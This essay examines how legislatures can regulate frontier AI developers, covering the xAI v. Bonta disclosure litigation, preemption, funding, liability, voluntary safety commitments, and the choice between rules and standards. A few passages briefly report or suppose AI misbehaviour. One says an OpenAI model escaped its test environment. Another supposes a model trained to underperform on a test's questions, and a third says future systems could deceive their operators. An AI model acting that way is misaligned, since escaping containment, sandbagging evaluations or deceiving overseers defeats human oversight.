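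The safer course is to let the regulator subpoena test records and let the developer challenge an excessive demand in court. If the regulator fears that staff will delete the records, it can seek a warrant without notifying the developer. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a neutral plan for choosing which workplaces to visit can justify a warrant for a safety inspection, even without evidence of a violation. These procedures may take a few days, which matters if a dangerous release is imminent, so a law might give the regulator a separate emergency power to delay the release.

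### Vagueness

Due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it demands and to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. This favors specific rules over broad goals. A developer can easily tell whether it made 100 attempts at each question in the Pathogen Methods Test, but it may not know until a lawsuit whether it took reasonable care to stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

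The advantage is smaller than it sounds. Courts have applied duties of reasonable care for centuries, and the Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law or laws that restrict speech, because it assumes that businesses will consult the rules before acting and can ask regulators to clarify them. A legislature can reduce the remaining risk by listing factors that count toward reasonable care, or by naming optional practices that satisfy the duty. A company also cannot easily claim that a duty to follow its own safety framework is too vague to understand, because it wrote the framework. Vagueness is therefore a reason to draft a broad duty carefully, but it does not rule one out.

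### *xAI v. Bonta*

The most important test so far of how these rights apply to AI developers concerns a California law that is mainly about training data, not catastrophic risk. Assembly Bill 2013, which the governor signed in September 2024, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material and how the developer cleaned them. Developers do not have to publish the data itself. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to systems released since January 2022, except for certain security, aviation and defense systems. It contains no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

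Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a brief summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. Sokhansanj reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also posted summaries and did not sue.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to block enforcement while the case went on, and made three claims. The company said that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets were trade secrets. Publishing them would destroy its right to exclude others, which it called a taking in itself under *Cedar Point*. It also argued that the law failed the ordinary balancing test, because xAI had begun investing in early 2023, before any legislator had introduced the bill. On free speech, it said that the law dictated content and discriminated by viewpoint, and it pointed to the exemptions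 and to a legislative document that mentioned bias in training data. Finally, it called the law vague because the statute did not define "dataset" or "data point" or say how much detail a summary needed.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. He rejected the state's argument that xAI had no standing to sue. The company faced a credible threat of enforcement, according to PPC Land (2026), because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it and the company plainly did not want to disclose more. On the merits, xAI had to show that it would probably win, and Bernal found that it had not done so on any of its three claims.

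The trade secret claim failed because it was too general. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had mostly described what AI companies generally do, without alleging that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Having to describe a secret in order to protect it is awkward, but courts often let litigants file such details under seal.

The speech claim was a closer call. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use, according to long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. The passage about bias was not in the statute but came from a labor federation that supported the bill. Bernal then chose the *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has seldom used outside cases about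 misleading advertising. He thought that at least some consumers could probably learn something useful from a summary of training data. But he thought later evidence might show that the law went further than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

On vagueness, Bernal observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. A list of topics can give fair notice even if it is not exhaustive. Some questions about the law's coverage, such as whether it extends to systems licensed from other developers, could wait until a company actually faced them.

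The decision is a modest win for California. It shows that a developer needs specific evidence to stop a disclosure law early in a lawsuit, but it does not settle what would happen if a developer had such evidence.

xAI, which has since changed its name to SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In May it argued that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward, and that the judge had relied on speculation that the state might come up with a better one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The argument has some force, because *Central Hudson* makes the state justify its law. California replied that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI still had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

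Several outside groups backed the state, including the Knight Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against the government. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard when a law helps accurate information about products reach the public. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups wants the court to apply *Zauderer* and compares the summaries to ingredient labels, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

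The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, nine days after *Sanchez*. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings on drug-price and climate disclosures. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Bernal has paused the case in the lower court, and developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

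The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the court applied strict scrutiny to factual summaries, it would also endanger the published frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten those laws less. After *Sanchez*, the court seems unlikely to apply strict scrutiny to required disclosures of plain facts about a company's own product. A narrower ruling for California under the intermediate test seems more probable, and companies could still challenge the evidence for each new disclosure duty.

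### Extra limits on states

State legislatures face two further limits that Congress does not. One is preemption. Congress can displace state AI laws expressly, and a state law is also preempted if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a draft bill from two House members would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

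In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order states to refrain from legislating. Preemption has to work through a federal law that regulates private parties or gives them rights. A bill that sets federal duties for developers and shields them from additional state duties fits that description better than a bare moratorium. The president has less power over state law than Congress does. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

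The other limit is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law. A developer might argue that an Illinois rule on testing is an attempt to govern California, since most of its effect may be in San Francisco. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs although nearly all the pork came from other states. California had imposed the same rule on its own farmers and regulated only what people sold within its borders. An AI law that covers models offered to a state's residents, wherever the developer trained them, follows this pattern. A law that regulated training elsewhere for a model nobody offered in the state would be much harder to defend in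 court.

### Agency and firm compared

Under the goals-and-funding view, legislatures would treat a frontier developer much like an agency. The law lets them give detailed commands to both, within the limits above, so whether the comparison holds depends on practical considerations.

The biggest difference between an agency and a developer is their purpose. CAISI has only its public tasks, whereas a company's directors normally answer to shareholders, who may care about safety but also want a return. Some developers have tried to change this. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. If Congress announces that AI models should not help anyone build a biological weapon, an agency with that goal in its statute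 has to act on it, while a developer may sincerely agree and still decide that another month of testing is not worth the lost sales.

The harm would also fall mostly on other people. A developer whose model contributed to an epidemic could lose everything it owned, but the damage might be many times larger, and limited liability protects its investors from the rest. Officials do not bear the losses from their mistakes either. But unlike an agency that approves a model too quickly, a developer earns revenue from the release, so it has a reason to take risks that the public would reject.

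Congress also lacks the budget and appointment powers over a developer that it can use to correct an agency. Investors and customers fund a developer, and its board picks the chief executive. Congress can call that executive to a hearing, subpoena documents or attach conditions to government contracts, but a company with plenty of other customers can turn the contracts down. For most purposes, Congress therefore has to rely on the statute itself, and if the statute sets a goal without imposing a duty, Congress has little to use against a company that ignores it.

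Legislators can also see less of what a company does than of what an agency does. Congress's auditors and an agency's inspector general can examine the agency's work, and members of the public can request its records. Nobody outside a developer has a general right to see a failed safety test or learn how many hours staff spent on it. This is a good argument for specific reporting duties. Legislators can require a developer to report a model's score on a virology test, the number of attempts and any change to the test since the last model, even if they do not know how the test should work.

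Competition widens the difference between agencies and developers. No rival agency takes CAISI's place if it spends an extra month on a test, but a developer that delays a release by a month may lose customers to one that does not. Its managers may also reasonably fear that their caution will achieve nothing if the other company's model is just as dangerous. A duty that binds all developers removes part of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, so some companies might welcome it. However, it cannot remove the pressure from developers outside the law's reach, and a slow or pointless procedure gives those developers an advantage.

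Unlike an agency, a company can also move. The threat of leaving matters most when a single state regulates work done within its borders, since a company can train a model in a data center elsewhere. It matters less when the duty depends on selling to the state's residents, because a company can then escape it only by giving up those customers. Few developers would abandon the whole American market to avoid a test. But a law tied to sales may miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally, so a legislature worried about internal use has to regulate the developer as well as the product, which Congress can do more easily than a state.

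The strongest argument for giving companies more freedom is that they know their own models best. A developer's staff have usually worked with a new model for weeks or months before outsiders see it. They know which tests it can pass by luck and which prompts bring out abilities it does not normally show. The case against fixing tests in law is therefore even stronger for developers than for CAISI.

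The same knowledge also lets a company choose a test that it expects to pass. An agency has less to gain from doing this, although a president who wants good news could push it to. So a legislature that lets developers choose their methods also needs a way to check those choices. A law might require the developer to explain why its test would detect the danger and to let an outside expert repeat the test.

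Developers can also challenge a new duty in court, whereas CAISI has no free speech or property rights to assert against Congress. A developer can seek an injunction before the duty has prevented any harm, and even a weak case may delay the law for months if a judge pauses it. Legislatures therefore have reason to prefer duties they can justify with evidence, and another reason to be careful with sweeping demands for information.

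The comparison with agencies best supports the rule that a legislature should not fix technical details it cannot judge or keep up to date. That rule applies even more strongly to companies. The fixed duties that suit CAISI, such as deadlines and required reports, also suit companies. But letting experts choose the method does not justify giving a developer only a goal and some money. An agency that receives a goal and a budget also has a public mission, leaders whom elected officials choose and a legislature that can look inside it. A frontier developer has none of these by default, so a legislature that wants the same effort from a developer has to require it by law or find some other reason to expect it.

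## When goals and funding are enough without a legal duty

A drafter should first decide whether a problem needs a legal duty. Developers do a lot of safety work that no law requires, partly because a dangerous model could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Public money, a public promise or the threat of liability may lead them to do more. A duty makes sense where these incentives don't lead developers to do enough.

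### A safeguard that is worth more to the public than to the developer

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs a developer $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, it prevents $500 million of harm a year (1 percent of $50 billion), so society gains $300 million after the cost of the safeguard. But the developer would bear only $10 billion of the loss from an accident, through lost business and any damages it had to pay. The safeguard therefore saves the developer an average of $100 million a year, half of what it costs, so a company that cares only about profit would not adopt it.

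The other $40 billion is an external harm, meaning it falls on people outside the company. A policy has to make up the missing $100 million to change the developer's decision.

| Policy | What would make the developer install the safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | More than $100 million a year, on condition that it installs the safeguard | Someone has to specify the safeguard and check that it works. |
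| Public research | A discovery that brings the cost below $100 million a year | The research may fail. |
| Public promise | More than $100 million a year in lost business if it breaks its word | Outsiders have to notice. |
| Liability | Losses of more than $20 billion if the accident happens | The developer may not have $20 billion. |
| Legal duty | An expected penalty of more than $100 million a year | Someone has to know that the safeguard is worth requiring, and catch violations. |

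The public would pay $100 million for the subsidy and avoid $400 million of expected harm. But a legislature needs to know as much about a specific safeguard to subsidize it as to require it, so legislators' lack of expertise is no reason to prefer this kind of subsidy to a rule. An unconditional grant requires less knowledge, but the developer can spend the money on work it had already planned.

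The penalty need not be enormous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 draft bill with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a year without the safeguard could bring $365 million in fines. The developer would install it if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above about 27 percent.

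The developer would need no outside incentive if it bore more than 40 percent of the loss. This suggests sorting risks roughly by how much of the loss falls on the developer. When a model gives customers wrong answers, the company that sells it bears most of the harm because customers can leave, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will be people who never bought it.

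### What public money can buy

Public money is most useful for work that no single company has much reason to pay for. If a developer found a reliable way to measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon, it would bear the whole cost, and its rivals could copy the method. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have CAISI catalog existing methods of testing AI systems, assess how well they work, and help build testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems, with American allies. A separate section covers the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers outside the big companies access to computing power.

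Government testing is another good use of the money, because officials have classified knowledge that companies lack. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

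CAISI does this on very little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had $1.85 billion, including at least $55 million for AI, Federal Budget IQ reports. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $20 million a year. He thinks it needs closer to $100 million and proposed that sum in committee, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The Great American AI Act draft, which he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, would provide $300 million over three years. Such bills usually only authorize spending, and Congress still has to appropriate the money.

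Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, has reported a budget of £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. Developers spend far more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. At that rate, CAISI's yearly budget would have paid for about half a day of computing, and $100 million for about five days.

Testing a model costs much less than building one, so CAISI does not need to match this spending. Its harder problem is hiring. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. People who prefer funding to legal duties therefore have a strong reason to support a much bigger budget for CAISI.

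Some promises of funding involve no new money. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the White House budget office to look for existing grant programs that could support AI tools for finding software flaws. If such a program uses its available money for these tools, other applicants may get less.

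### Conditions on grants and contracts

Funding works more like a rule when it comes with conditions. A 2025 order from Trump requires developers that sell language models to the federal government to meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. Congress could similarly forbid agencies to buy any frontier model that CAISI had not tested. In the example above, a contract that required the safeguard would be enough if it brought the developer more than $100 million a year in profit.

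The federal government can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funds to states whose laws it considered onerous, as Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* explains. The whole broadband program was worth $42.5 billion. A state may therefore have to choose between the money and its AI law.

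The Constitution limits such conditions. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress must state a condition on states clearly and relate it to the purpose of the money, and it may not threaten to withhold so much that states have no real choice. The Supreme Court gave private recipients some protection in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), which held that the government could not make groups that took its money for work against HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A grant condition that requires a recipient to let CAISI test a model would be easier to defend than one that requires it to endorse the government's view of AI risk.

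Officials can also use purchasing power for ends that have little to do with safety. Anthropic insisted on usage guidelines in its government contracts, which led to a bitter dispute with the Defense Department, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the department then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic sued. Whichever side was right, the department was using its position as a buyer to pressure Anthropic over the company's own restrictions. A legislature that wants government purchasing to make AI safer should write the conditions into the statute and leave officials little room to add their own.

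### How voluntary promises have fared

In the example, a promise to the government helps only if breaking it would cost the developer more than $100 million a year. Such a loss is unlikely unless outsiders can tell whether the developer kept its promise.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models, protect the model weights and report publicly on risks. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications for evidence. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero.

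The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret gets a zero, and some signatories develop few models of their own. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company broke its promise or kept it without disclosing how. Even a high score does not show that the promise made a difference, because the company might have done the same work anyway.

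The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were easier to check in one respect. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework would name the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that level. The companies were to publish these thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. Soon after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to keep part of the promise.

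By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published related documents. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before Seoul, so the promise does not explain theirs, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the days around the French summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Published frameworks are easy to count, but it is much harder to learn whether a company has stopped work on a model because the model crossed a threshold. Still, the voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to copy, and three states now require large developers to have one.

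The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review that outsiders can barely check. The head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final order does not authorize any licensing requirement.

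Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI had announced in June that it would comply, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it had submitted its Astra model. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise, but the public's only evidence is the company's own statement.

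The government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well on a leaked test, but it could still say which companies took part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes an assessment by federally funded research centers, whose staff could handle classified material and would not depend on developers for money.

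The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more concrete. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to see that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

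At first the accord had no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The deadline for the board committees is softer. The companies only "will aim to" have them meet by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

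None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too soon to say whether the companies had kept their word. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. The new dates make the accord more precise, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn that a company hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

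Companies sometimes hold back without a law. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment, and that it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's safety requirements. These decisions probably cost a lot of money, and they are the best evidence here that a developer may do more than the simple profit calculation predicts. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged its own model against them, and its restraint did not bind its competitors.

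OpenAI has asked for binding rules, including mandatory testing by CAISI before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests OpenAI has both safety concerns and business motives, since such testing would favor large, well-funded companies.

### Liability as an alternative to rules

Some lawyers and economists would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause than tell them how to prevent it. In the example, a developer that had to pay for the whole $50 billion accident would gain $300 million a year from the safeguard, after paying for it. The developer would install the safeguard even if legislators didn't know it existed, and would have a reason to look for something cheaper or better. A company that faces only a fixed rule has little reason to go beyond it. Liability also avoids the cost of inspecting companies that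 never cause an accident.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that liability has an advantage over safety regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. This is usually true of AI developers. Liability works badly, he argues, when a company could not pay for the harm it caused or would probably escape a lawsuit.

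Both problems are serious when the harm is catastrophic. If the developer in the example is worth $15 billion, it cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards. The safeguard is then worth at most $150 million a year to the developer, so it still declines to adopt the safeguard. The biggest developers are worth far more, but an epidemic could do trillions of dollars of damage.

Victims would also have to show that a particular model helped the attacker and that better precautions would have prevented the harm. The developer might argue that the attacker alone was responsible. Suppose the developer could afford the full $50 billion but expects to pay it only a third of the time, and nothing otherwise. Its average loss from an accident would be about $17 billion, less than the $20 billion needed to justify the safeguard.

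Supporters of liability answer that a law could require developers to buy insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk would check their safeguards. The Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, but that insurance and a shared industry fund together cover only about $16 billion per accident. AI insurers would also have little past data for setting prices.

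Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a smaller accident through conduct that also risked a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay something while it still had the money. But this works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur.

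Liability is a good main tool for harms that victims can trace to a developer and the developer can afford to compensate, such as losses from a faulty product. For catastrophic risks, it works better alongside a legal duty, and Shavell also favored combining the two. A drafter should state that meeting the duty does not block a lawsuit. Otherwise, the developer has much less reason to do more than the duty requires.

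### When to rely on funding alone

Funding alone makes sense when developers would want to use the results. If public research cut the cost of the safeguard from $200 million to $80 million a year, the developer would install it because its own benefit is $100 million. The government would not need to require the safeguard, and it could give the same research to every other developer.

Setting goals and funding work is also sensible when nobody yet knows what to require. For example, researchers are still working out how to tell from a model's internal workings whether it is hiding something. Requiring developers to use the current methods might produce a lot of paperwork and false confidence, whereas a grant could help improve those methods.

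Funding is enough only if the people who receive it can do the work without the cooperation of a reluctant developer. Academics can study models with downloadable weights, but CAISI still depends on developers for access to unreleased ones. Congress can therefore fund a better biology test without imposing a duty, but it should not count on funding to make every developer run the test before release and report a bad score.

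Finally, relying on funding is reasonable only if early failures would be small and visible, because legislators could still add a duty afterward. It is a poor choice if the first clear failure might be an epidemic. A funding law could require the agency to report after two years on which developers had adopted the results, and legislators could then impose a duty on the rest.

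## Choosing the form of each duty

A frontier safety law usually contains several duties, and a form that suits one may be wrong for another. For each duty, drafters therefore need to ask how often it will apply, how soon the right answer will change, whether one instruction can fit every developer, and whether anyone can measure the result before harm occurs.

### The cost of deciding in advance

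The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content in advance, as with a speed limit, and a standard if a court settles it afterward, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. "Broad duty" is a clearer name for this kind of standard, because it is closer to a duty of care than to a performance standard.

Whether a law sets a specific rule or a broad duty, someone has to work out what safe conduct is. Lawmakers do this once when they write a rule, whereas companies, regulators and courts repeat it every time a broad duty applies. A rule therefore tends to take more work to write but less to apply. The more often similar cases come up, the stronger the argument for a rule.

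As an example with invented figures, suppose a specific rule on testing models before release costs $10 million to write, because an agency has to study the tests, consult developers and defend its choice in court. Checking compliance then costs $0.2 million per release. A broad duty to test adequately costs only $2 million to write, but checking compliance costs $1 million per release, because lawyers and experts have to argue over what "adequately" means for each model. With 20 releases in the first year, the rule costs $14 million and the broad duty costs $22 million. With ten releases, they cost the same.

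The rule loses its advantage if it goes out of date quickly. If new models make the test useless after six months and the agency has to write another, the rule costs $24 million in the first year. Over a longer period, the rule saves $0.8 million per release compared with a broad duty that is already in force. Recovering the $10 million takes 12.5 releases, so each version has to last about seven and a half months.

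These sums leave out wrong decisions, which may cost much more than lawyers and paperwork. A decision is wrong if it allows the release of a dangerous model or holds back a harmless one. Suppose that a wrong decision costs the public $20 million on average, and that decisions are wrong for 5 percent of releases under an up-to-date rule, 25 percent under an outdated rule, and 10 percent under the broad duty. The table gives first-year costs in millions of dollars.

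| What happens | Writing and using the law | Wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad duty | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| Rule that stays up to date all year | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Rule that goes out of date after six months, with no rewrite | 14 | 60 | 74 |
| Rule that goes out of date after six months, with a prompt rewrite | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Rule that names a poor test from the start | 14 | 100 | 114 |

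The rewritten rule is more expensive than the broad duty if we count only administrative costs, but it is much better once we also count the cost of mistakes. Spending another $10 million on a new version prevents $40 million of mistakes. But a rule that nobody updates is worse than the broad duty, and a rule that was wrong from the beginning is much worse. So the expense of rewriting rules is a weaker objection to them than the possibility that nobody will update them, or that nobody knows what they should say.

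Catastrophic risk strengthens this conclusion. The safeguard in the earlier example prevented $500 million of expected harm a year, 50 times the cost of writing the rule. Drafters will rarely have real figures for these harms and costs, but they can often tell which form would lead to fewer serious mistakes. For the worst risks, they should usually choose that form.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. Rules are known for catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct, but this is partly because lawmakers keep them simple. A more detailed testing rule could exempt a minor update to a model that passed the full test last month. Each exception makes the rule fit better, but it also takes more work to write and gives companies another point to dispute.

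### Similar firms and measurable results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing results. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, a prescriptive rule at the acting stage, and a performance standard at the results stage. They assume that a firm can usually work out how to prevent harm more cheaply than the government can, but lacks the motive to do so. The legislature therefore has to use the firm's knowledge without relying on its motives.

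Under their test, the choice of form depends on how similar the regulated firms are and how easily the government can measure results. Firms count as similar only if their operations resemble one another and change little over time.

| | Firms similar and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results easy to measure** | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
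| **Results hard to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based regulation |

In the top left box, Coglianese and Lazer generally expect a performance standard to cost less, because each firm can look for the least expensive method. In the bottom left box, the government can study one firm and apply what it learns to the rest.

When developers work in similar ways, it is easier to find a safety practice that works for all of them, but that doesn't guarantee anyone has found one. If every developer stored its model weights in the same way and nobody knew how to protect them, a prescriptive rule would leave them all vulnerable to the same attack. Schuett and colleagues address this by asking how well people understand the risk and whether they know what conduct would reduce it. They also ask how much legal certainty matters and how far the firms' interests match the public's. A drafter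 should prescribe a practice only if people understand the risk well and know how to reduce it.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that firms do not look for every worthwhile improvement on their own, because looking costs money and may turn up nothing. Management-based regulation can therefore be useful even though it tells firms to do what a well-run firm might be expected to do anyway. A firm that has to look may find precautions that pay for themselves. It may also find precautions that help the public but lose the firm money, and it will probably ignore those unless the law makes it act on its plan. Massachusetts made heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans to reduce their use but did not make them follow the plans. California's SB 53 is stronger in this respect because it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

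### Why rare catastrophes defeat performance standards

A performance standard for AI may appeal as a compromise, because legislators would say how much risk they will accept and developers would decide how to stay below that level. But compliance would be hard to measure, since the result that matters most is a catastrophe, which regulators hope never to observe.

In the earlier example, a safeguard cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Suppose a law sets 1 percent as the limit. A developer without the safeguard would still have an 82 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 90 percent for a developer with it. A regulator could therefore hardly tell from ten years without an accident whether a developer had broken the law. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance was no more than 1 percent, the regulator would need about 300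 company-years without an accident. Six developers would take 50 years to accumulate that many, and today's models would be out of use by then.

A clear violation of a safety goal shows up only when an accident happens. This is a much smaller problem for fuel economy, because a regulator can test a car before many people have bought it, and a car that misses its target only burns some extra fuel.

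Coglianese and Lazer accept measuring a substitute for the result if the substitute tracks the result closely. For instance, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector in the chimney. A model's score on a biology test is a much weaker substitute. A higher score probably means more danger, but nobody knows how much more, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the relationship against.

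The substitute may also stop working once companies have a reason to optimize for it. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test's specific questions while leaving most of the model's dangerous knowledge intact. Schuett and colleagues expect future systems to become able to deceive their operators, which would make any safety test harder to trust.

Performance standards can still work for narrower results. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standard-setting bodies could state how well a model should resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Testers can measure this before release, and developers can choose how to achieve it. Passing would provide useful evidence that the model withstood certain attacks, but it would not show that the model will not contribute to a disaster.

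Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on both management-based proposals, is more doubtful about performance standards for AI in general. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that regulators will often be unable to define a clear test for an algorithm, and asks how safe is safe enough. He makes an exception for AI inside a larger system that regulators can test separately. Coglianese and Crum give the example of AI-assisted brakes, which could face the same test as any other brakes. A general-purpose model has no single job comparable to braking.

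### The case for management duties

Under the 2003 test, management-based regulation suits AI if the technology changes too fast for most prescriptive rules and its worst results are too rare to measure. Coglianese and Crum reach that conclusion for AI as a whole. They would have a company record what a system is for, look for ways it could fail, adopt precautions, check whether these work and revise them. The company would continue this cycle after release. The law could give regulators access to the records and require an outside auditor to review the plan.

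Coglianese and Crum illustrate the value of such a review with a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but it could not consistently classify her. The human who should have taken over was distracted. Coglianese and Crum think that an outside reviewer might have told the company to do more testing at night, though this is easier to see in hindsight. A rule requiring night tests could have had the same effect, but only if somebody had thought of it in advance. A duty to search for failures can uncover dangers that no legislator has thought about.

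Management duties can vary in strength. Coglianese and Crum suggest that drafters start by asking what the worst outcome could be. A bad film recommendation system might lose its owner some subscribers, so it needs little supervision. For systems that could do more damage, or have already caused problems, the law could require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure or a regulator's approval of the plan. It could also add a few prescriptive rules where the right response is obvious. For example, a chatbot might have to provide crisis line information when someone asks it for instructions on self-harm.

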